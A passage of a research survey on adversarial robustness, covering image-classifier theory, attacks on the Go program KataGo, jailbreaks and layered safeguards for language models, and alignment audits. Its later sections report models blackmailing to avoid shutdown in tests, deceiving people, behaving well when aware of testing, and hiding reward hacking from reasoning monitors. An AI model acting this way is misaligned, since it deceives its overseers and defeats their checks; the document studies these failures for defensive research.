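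The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class moves the mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

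No classifier can escape this conflict. Let $u$ be a classifier's error rate on unattacked inputs whose first feature agrees with the label, and $v$ its error rate on those whose first feature disagrees. Its overall error rate is

$$\delta = p\,u + (1-p)\,v$$

After the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution of the other class. If the first feature equals $y$, the attacked input looks just like an unattacked input with label $-y$ whose first feature disagrees. The classifier answers $-y$ on such inputs with probability $1-v$, so it gives the correct answer, $y$, with probability only $v$. If the first feature equals $-y$, the same reasoning gives a probability of $u$. Accuracy under this attack is therefore

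$$p\,v + (1-p)\,u \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(p\,u + (1-p)\,v\big) = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The term $p\,v$ appears on both sides, and $p^2/(1-p)$ is at least $1-p$ whenever $p$ is at least one half. For $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. Disagreeing inputs make up only 5% of the unattacked ones, so a classifier with 1% error can get at most a fifth of them wrong, but the attack makes 95% of all inputs look like them.

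Real networks showed a similar loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 92.20% accurate, while the one they trained against changes of 8/255 was 79.57% accurate on unaltered pictures and 41.93% accurate under attack. On handwritten digits, training against small changes did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The proof requires that the attacker can make one class look exactly like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) checked whether this is possible on real datasets. Any two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54/255 in some color value, almost seven times the attacker's limit. If all possible pictures from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible picture is perfectly accurate and withstands every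 change smaller than $r$.

Building this classifier would require every possible picture of each class, not only those in the dataset, and a larger sample would contain closer pairs. Bartoldson and colleagues later found attacked pictures, within 8/255 of a real one, that people took for a different animal, so the classes are not cleanly separated everywhere. But such pictures are rare, and Yang and colleagues make a good case that the large loss of accuracy came mostly from the training methods. They found that robust networks were much less accurate on new pictures than on training pictures, and that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap.

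### Geometry in many dimensions

Other results concern the shape of high-dimensional space. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500-dimensional space. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a gradient search along the inner sphere found errors an average of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

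They proved that any model with some errors has this problem. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same bell-curve function as in randomized smoothing. With 500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, this is $2.33/22.4$, or about 0.10. Doubling the distance would take an error rate of about two in a million.

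The bound holds because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any equator. In 500 dimensions, a random point is typically about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, from the plane of a given equator. Errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole, but a cap that covers 1% of the surface still reaches almost to the equator, where most of the other points are.

The bound does not apply to a model with no errors. A simpler network trained on an unlimited supply of points learned a correct boundary and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on only a million points, more than 300 of the 500 axes of its boundary were wrong, yet 20 million random tests found no errors.

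*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives a related bound for copies of a picture with Gaussian noise added, so it applies to photographs even though they don't lie on a sphere. If a classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong, the bound implies that at least half of all the copies lie within 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from an error. For CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, that is a Euclidean distance of 0.23, while the noise itself moves a picture by about 5.5. This bound also weakens as the error rate falls.

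Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound for pictures with values between 0 and 1. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible pictures. The share of that class's pictures that are misclassified or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of an error is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

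$U$ is the class's highest density relative to a uniform distribution over all possible pictures. If $U$ is 1, at least 93% of the pictures have an error within a distance of 0.5. But real classes are far more concentrated. If a class used only half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, $U$ would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula would give no guarantee at distances below about 18.

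For the standard limit of 8/255 per value, the formula gives a negative number even when $U$ is 1, so it guarantees nothing either. Shafahi and colleagues showed that the bound cannot be made much stronger in this case.

Shafahi and colleagues also questioned whether the number of dimensions is the real problem. Enlarging a handwritten digit by repeating each pixel adds dimensions, but the change needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the picture's side length. Digits enlarged to 3,136 values were much easier to protect than CIFAR-10 pictures with 3,072, which suggests that the variety of the pictures matters more. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), however, reports experimental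 evidence that dimension has an effect.

Even on digits, geometry alone would have allowed about five times as much robustness as an actual network achieved. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. The errors of an actual network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of 1.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

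### Predictive features that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks are fragile because they use real patterns in the data that people cannot see. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. If each picture has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when $y f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. The weak features in the toy example of Tsipras and colleagues are useful but not robust, because the average of $y f(x)$ is 0.03 without an attack and −0.03 with one.

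To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures slightly so that an ordinary network assigned them to other classes, then relabeled them to match. An altered picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it classified unaltered test pictures well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real cats. Different networks learn similar patterns, which also explains why an attack on one often works on another.

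In a second experiment, they used an adversarially trained network to make pictures containing mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network.

These experiments give strong evidence that useful but fragile features exist, but they don't give strong evidence that such features cause every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention adversarial examples that Nakkiran built without using these features. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that networks with random weights, which have learned no features from data, also have adversarial examples. The theory also sets no limit on robustness, because a network could learn to ignore the fragile features.

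### How large a smooth model must be

A robust model's output should change slowly as its input changes, so its Lipschitz constant should be small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that this takes many parameters. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise in their labels would allow without memorization, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of

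$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Keeping the constant small therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, while just fitting the data takes about $n$. The proof assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the parameters are not extremely large, and that the data satisfies isoperimetry, which means that any function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.

Because of that property, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ matches $n$ random labels with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

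Bubeck and Sellke estimated from their law that a robust network for handwritten digits needs between one and ten million parameters. In experiments, robustness appeared between 200,000 and three million. For ImageNet they estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robust networks at the time had at most about a billion. They called these comparisons highly speculative, partly because they had to guess the data's effective dimension, which is lower than the number of pixels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that without the isoperimetry assumption, the bound drops to $\sqrt{n/p}$ and no longer depends on dimension.

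Meeting the law's minimum size is not enough to make a model robust. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is at most about 154 million. The WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million parameters, but it reached only 57.14% robust accuracy without extra training images.

### The 2026 study of perceptual dimension

The newest theory concerns how much of the space of possible pictures a network assigns to a class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network labels, for example, "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise, followed the gradient that raised the network's confidence in "cat", and stopped at 90%.

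They then measured how many directions the samples spread out in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

This equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and is smaller if a few dominate. For instance, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18 = 2$.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robustness, and about 10 for natural pictures of one class. A second measure, based on distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, gave similar results. Its region for a string of random letters had as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

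A region that extends in almost every direction should lie close to every picture. To make this precise, Salvatore and colleagues modeled the region as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ dimensions and estimated its squared distance from a random point:

$$\text{distance}^2 \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\!\Big(0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big)^2$$

The squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ directions, so each of these adds 1/6 to the average squared distance. Along the other $d$ directions, the point is typically $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the center, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius $R$ counts. With $D = 3{,}072$, the first term, $(D-d)/6$, falls from 509 when $d = 20$ to 2 when $d = 3{,}060$.

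In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times as far as changes of 8/255 can reach. The formula therefore gives the direction of the effect but does not explain why attacks succeed on the standard test. The distances they measured for real non-robust networks were much closer to zero.

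Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy rose as the dimension of the class regions fell. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 250. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dog and horse had ratios between 80 and 140. Some samples from these regions looked like the right animal, while samples from high-dimensional regions looked like noise.

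This evidence is correlational. Salvatore and colleagues varied the dimension on its own only in the ellipsoid model, and nobody had trained any of the 18 networks specifically to reduce it. The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and a tiny change to it is enough to make a fragile network 90% confident, so the network's samples are still almost pure noise and their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. A high dimension is partly another sign that the network is easy to fool. A causal test would train networks to reduce the dimension of these regions and check whether they became harder to attack.

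### Human vision as a counterexample

People recognize photographs accurately, and changes of 8/255 seldom mislead them. A theorem that ruled out accurate and robust classification by any system would also rule it out for people. Human vision is therefore good evidence against applying the sphere bound or the toy trade-off directly to photographs, but it isn't evidence against the results on data and model size, because people may have enough of both.

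It is less clear how well people meet both demands. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. In their toy example, people would correspond to the classifier that uses only the first feature and is only 95% accurate.

Researchers also cannot compute gradients through a person's brain, so they usually test people on images designed to fool a neural network. Attacks designed against a different model are among the weakest tests of a defense. These tests therefore give only an upper bound on human robustness, and nobody knows how much lower the true figure is.

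Attacks made to fool networks sometimes fool people too. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, human raters made some of the same mistakes as the network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people agreed with machines' labels for adversarial images at well above the rate expected by chance. This suggests that people notice some of what networks respond to, but not that they would misread an ordinary photograph.

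Those raters still did far better on the attacked images than the best network on the leaderboard, so much better robustness at 8/255 is very likely possible. The forecast that robustness will level off near 90% with scaling comes from a fitted curve, not from any of these theorems.

### What the theories predicted

Schmidt and colleagues made the most useful prediction. In 2018 they suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small for robust training, and in 2019 adding more photographs raised the record by more than six points. The later success of synthetic pictures fits their theory less well, because their bound applies to every learning algorithm, including one that first trains an image generator on the same 50,000 pictures. In the 2025 study by Wu, Song and colleagues, a vision transformer gained 17 points from such a generator's pictures, so networks trained without synthetic pictures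 had not yet reached the full robustness that the original data allowed.

Yang and colleagues' prediction also held up. They expected better generalization to improve accuracy and robustness together, and the record-holding networks improved on both between 2020 and 2024.

In one respect, the sphere results don't match the results for image classifiers. On the spheres, a model can become much more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors, whereas adversarial training made image classifiers more robust but less accurate. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that real data might behave differently. They also inferred that adversarial examples on the spheres have no distinguishing feature that a detector could find. The failure of the detectors that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 fits that conclusion, but ten other detectors had already failed by 2017.

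Bubeck and Sellke explained an advantage of large networks that Mądry and colleagues had already observed, but their rough estimate for ImageNet is a prediction. Ilyas and colleagues explained why attacks transfer between networks, but their method of making a robust dataset requires a network that is already robust. Salvatore and colleagues predict that robustness requires lower-dimensional regions, but nobody has yet tested this by directly training networks to have them.

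None of these theories led to a new kind of defense that held up. Adversarial training, the one empirical approach that held up, is older than all of them.

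## Tests outside image classification: Go programs and language models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from images. The slow progress on CIFAR-10 would matter little to people who work on other systems if neural networks failed this way only on images. Researchers have run closely equivalent experiments on programs that play the board game Go, with much the same result. Language models are harder to compare because they have no test as clean as RobustBench and because companies surround them with other defenses.

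### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 points, and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of search steps per move, called visits, measures how much computation it uses to choose a move.

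Robustness looks easy to achieve in Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealized versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an attacker can only make legal moves. They also see no basic conflict in Go between ordinary and robust performance, whereas Tsipras and colleagues proved that there is one for their toy data.

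Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not compute gradients through it, so gradient masking would not have protected KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. It started with random parameters and played against an early version of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

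The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbade such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But repeating the procedure against the patched program produced a new adversary with a different and much better strategy.

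The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often that estimate drops only one move before the capture. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate it is already much stronger than the best human players. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

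The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team studied its games, learned the strategy, and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgment of ring-shaped groups. People have also used the same strategy to beat several other leading programs.

Extra search made KataGo only slightly harder to beat. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% at one million visits per move and 72% at ten million, with 50 games played at each setting. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

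### Three defenses for Go programs

David Wu, KataGo's developer, tried the first defense. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-written positions with the ring strategy already under way, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, with no wins in 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same strategy.

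Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on later versions of KataGo. One adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that uses no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

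The second defense was a Go version of adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues had KataGo play 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but the ninth adversary, which it had not yet faced in training, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

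The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Wu had suggested that because convolutions combine information from neighboring points, KataGo evaluates whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program from scratch to the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. It lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

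| Defense | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Win rate of a new or retrained adversary at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | a few percent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% |

KataGo without any of these defenses would probably lose between 82% and 97% of games at this setting, judging by Wang and colleagues' results with more and less search, so the two kinds of adversarial training helped. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary from an early starting point. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the ninth adversary took only 26% as much computation as the program it defeated, and the fresh one took less than 5%.

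A later design looks better, but its test was easier. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the ring attack's success rate was 70.44% against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. These games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, so they are weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. Tseng and colleagues' three defenses also did well against old attacks.

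The Go results follow the same pattern as image classification. Defenders could stop any fixed attack with little effort, but an adaptive attack succeeded again, and adversarial training gave real but partial protection. The programs also make errors that people avoid, since a novice can learn to defend against the ring strategy from a short explanation. The problem therefore extends beyond images and beyond attacks limited to small changes in the input.

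The Go studies are much weaker evidence about how hard the problem is to solve. Only a few people worked on it, for about two years, and Wu used only a tiny share of KataGo's training on the ring positions because he also wanted to preserve its strength in normal games. Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues likewise suggested that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so they thought the main need was for more varied attacks that take less computation to find. They also suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because playing only against an equal gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. Training against a varied population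 of opponents might work better.

### Why language models are a harder problem

Developers want their language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Rando and colleagues argue that such problems are harder than the image problem in three ways, and that another decade of work could therefore pass without meaningful progress.

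They first claim that the problems are harder to define. A picture of a cat has a correct label, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and even people can have trouble judging whether an answer would help someone do damage. The 8/255 limit also has no natural equivalent. It ensures that the correct label stays the same, but a forbidden answer is wrong whatever the input, so researchers let the attacker write anything.

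The same change has happened in unlearning, which means making a model forget something it learned in training. Unlearning in a small classifier had an exact goal, which was to make the model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular training example. A developer may now want a language model to forget the Harry Potter books. But the model could also have learned the plot from Wikipedia, reviews and fan discussions, so it is no longer clear which data it would have to forget.

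The second claim is that the problems are harder to solve. Text changes in whole words or pieces of words, so an attacker cannot take the small gradient steps that work on pixels. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, human experts still found better attacks on language models than automated searches did. This also hinders defenders, because adversarial training depends on a strong automatic attack. Developers of language models have mostly had to train on known attacks, the approach that failed in Go. They also cannot build certified defenses without a precise statement of what the attacker may change.

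Rando and colleagues cite several language-model defenses that, like earlier defenses for image classifiers, proved less robust when re-tested than their original evaluations had suggested. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, announced an automated technique that defeats even the best-defended systems.

Third, they claim that the results are harder to evaluate. Checking an attack on a classifier means comparing two labels. With language models, researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defense uses that same judge to block answers before the user sees them, it will get a perfect score even if the judge misses many harmful answers. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect safety score, so a test has to measure usefulness too, but there is no agreed list of what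 a general-purpose model should be able to do. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

### Objections to the pessimistic view

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their position. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have become more ambitious, moving from toy problems to real security. On this view, researchers could have set a narrow test for language models too, for example by allowing an attacker to add only a few words, but chose not to. Rando and colleagues partly agree, and recommend that papers aiming at scientific understanding return to narrow, formal problems where progress is measurable.

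Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors on images. A classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a language model only has to avoid certain content altogether. Some researchers have therefore looked for signals inside a model that precede any forbidden answer. Rando and colleagues reply that the same information can take many forms, and that detectors for adversarial images relied on a similar idea before Carlini and Wagner broke them.

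The other two objections are more practical. One is that companies may be able to make failures rare enough by surrounding a model with other safeguards. Rando and colleagues answer that complicated, secret systems prevent the kind of testing that exposes weak defenses. The other is that newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. They accept that average behavior may have improved but say that worst-case behavior has barely improved. They made that judgment in early 2025, and later measurements make it look too pessimistic for some systems.

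### The effort needed to defeat deployed safeguards

The best evidence of progress is the increase in the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes to defeat and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes this kind of improvement to added layers of protection, including safety training at OpenAI and separate monitoring models, called classifiers, at Anthropic.

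The fortyfold difference somewhat overstates the progress. The 7-hour attack was new, but the 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so its time doesn't include the work someone else had done to find it. Two tests are also a very small sample. The institute's experts still defeated both systems, as they had every system they tested, and got answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Both systems would therefore have scored badly on robust accuracy.

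Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. KataGo had already shown that a system can be highly skilled without being robust. Robustness seemed to depend more on how much work a company had put into its defenses.

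FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that took part in both Go studies, measured robustness by how much it costs to break a model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four leading models against many combinations of the same known attack techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or computer security, then calculated the cost of finding one. That cost was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

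Like AutoAttack, this is a minimum test, because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, the kind that broke most image defenses. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and co-wrote both Go papers, discussed the results in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The episode estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Carlini needed about two days to break a typical image defense, but he had full access to the model, which the expert would not have.

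Gleave had worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and spent much of that time arguing that attackers would keep the advantage. He has changed his mind about one problem, which is stopping a language model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many exchanges. An attack on an image classifier only has to flip one label, but an attack on a language model has to convey what the attacker wants and keep the model producing help for thousands of words, without alerting any monitor that reads the exchange. Long, meaningful text gives defenders much more to detect than a small change to pixels.

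This argument is persuasive, especially coming from someone who used to believe the opposite. But it applies much less well to information with both good and bad uses, where a harmful request can look just like an ordinary one. Gleave himself is pessimistic about those cases.

### What a deployed product can do that a classifier cannot

In the standard image test, the attacker can practice unnoticed on a complete, unchanging copy of the classifier, but someone attacking a commercial language model usually has to send each attempt to the company that runs it.

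That company can put several checks between the request and the answer. One monitor may read the request before the model sees it. The model, trained to refuse, may reason in writing about whether to answer, and a second monitor can read this reasoning. A third checks the answer before the user sees it, and slower systems later look for suspicious patterns across a whole account. If Gleave could keep only one layer, he would make the model reason before answering and monitor the full transcript, because even a jailbroken model tends to write openly about the harm it is about to do. His second choice would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse.

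If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of attacks get through all of them, but if all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and an attacker will look for inputs that all the layers miss. Gleave warns about shared blind spots in the case of probes, which are monitors that read the model's internal signals and take little compute to run. Because probes rely on the same signals as the model, an input that fools the model may well fool them too.

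Limits on attempts matter because finding a jailbreak usually takes many failures. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker needs about a thousand accounts on average. This makes the model much more expensive to exploit, even though it is as fallible as before. In practice bans are weak, because resellers make new accounts easy to get. Gleave suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which at $20 per account would add about $20,000 to the cost in this example.

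A company can also fix a weakness after someone reports it, and the UK AI Security Institute works with developers to find weaknesses before attackers do. Retraining KataGo against the ring strategy was this kind of fix, and it stopped only known attacks. However, Tseng and colleagues let their adversaries practice without limit against a frozen opponent. They suggest that a program that can update while an attacker is still learning might do better, and a deployed product is closer to that.

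These protections can make a system less useful, much as robustness makes image classifiers less accurate. To be safe, a company may block many requests that resemble dangerous ones. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model. Such broad blocking is tolerable in biology, where few users need the blocked answers, but it works badly in computer security, because harmful code can closely resemble ordinary code and many customers pay for help writing code.

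Models with openly published parameters lose most of these protections. Users can run such a model on their own computers, switch off the monitors and retrain the model to stop refusing, and the developer cannot take back a flawed version. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model, and Davies estimates that this takes about a fifteenth of the effort needed for closed systems. Part of this difference arises because attackers can alter an open model, so it doesn't measure the value of the outer layers alone. Bans and limits on attempts would also do nothing about a model that misbehaves without an attacker.

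## The record of iterative alignment on deployed language models

Iterative alignment, the cycle of finding faults and training them away, mostly deals with models that misbehave without an attacker, for example by lying, cheating or overstepping their instructions. The published record covers only about two years, and most of it comes from the companies that build the models. The companies' test results improved a lot during 2025. Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to tell how much of such an improvement is real, because a model can also score better by hiding a fault or noticing that someone is testing it.

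### How an automated audit works

An automated audit uses three language models: an auditor, a target and a judge. The developer gives the auditor a scenario, for example that the target works as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or that its operators will soon shut it down unless it harms people. The auditor then tries to get the target to misbehave, and may write the files, messages and program outputs that the target sees. The judge reads the transcript and scores the target's behavior.

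Developers can respond to a fault with supervised fine-tuning, in which they write examples of better behavior for the model to imitate. They can also add similar situations to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behavior a grader scores highly. Or they can train the grader to recognize the fault. Then they run the audit again.

A good audit score, like high robust accuracy, can result from a weak search for failures. The judge can also miss subtle misconduct or flag harmless behavior. In his January 2026 post on Aligned, Jan Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

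Leike also mentions that Claude, Anthropic's own model, now does most of the transcript reading for his team. The auditor, the judge and the target may therefore have the same blind spots. A comment under the post raises this problem for automated alignment research in general. Scientists catch each other's mistakes partly because they make different ones, but closely related models may make the same mistakes and so fail to catch them.

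### Leike's evidence from 2025

Early in 2025, Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo. Companies were using far more reinforcement learning than before, and some in the field had long feared that this would produce models that pursue goals of their own and hide them. The first models trained this way behaved badly. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, and Anthropic reduced most of these rates before releasing the model in May.

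Audit results instead improved over the next six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike adds that results on fixed test sets and users' impressions also improved.

Leike's clearest example is agentic misalignment, which covers acts such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. Most earlier models would do this in tests. Anthropic added some supervised examples, reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data for training the grader. The rate fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and remained there when Leike wrote. He concludes that simple interventions work very well.

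Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, combined with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning seemed to contribute little. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

Leike's comparison shows that the released models behaved better in Anthropic's audits. It is weaker evidence of why they improved, because successive models differ in many ways besides the added training data. The timing is good evidence that the new data fixed agentic misalignment, but a near-zero rate of it on scenarios like those used in training is little evidence of how the models would behave in scenarios nobody has thought of. KataGo also stopped losing to the original ring attack once it had trained on it.

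Leike considers a more specific objection, that a model may behave well only while it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic estimated the size of this effect by examining a model's internal signals. It also found and removed a training dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests. The final model was less aware and also less misaligned, whereas one would expect it to be more misaligned if awareness explained the good scores. Leike therefore thinks that awareness played a minor part in the improvement, though he says he cannot speak for other companies' models. This is probably the best evidence in his post, but Anthropic produced all of it, and no outside group has published a replication of the 2025 comparison.

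Leike reports much less success with tasks that are hard to grade, such as judging which research ideas are promising. His team spent a good part of 2025 on methods for supervising models on such tasks and made little progress. They don't know why, but their best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the hard-to-grade tasks for which they have reliable answers, so methods that rely on reasoning have nothing to improve. The cycle has so far worked where developers can recognize faults.

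### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but a training run at Google shows how a penalty can make that reasoning misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

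Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose main passage on this is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

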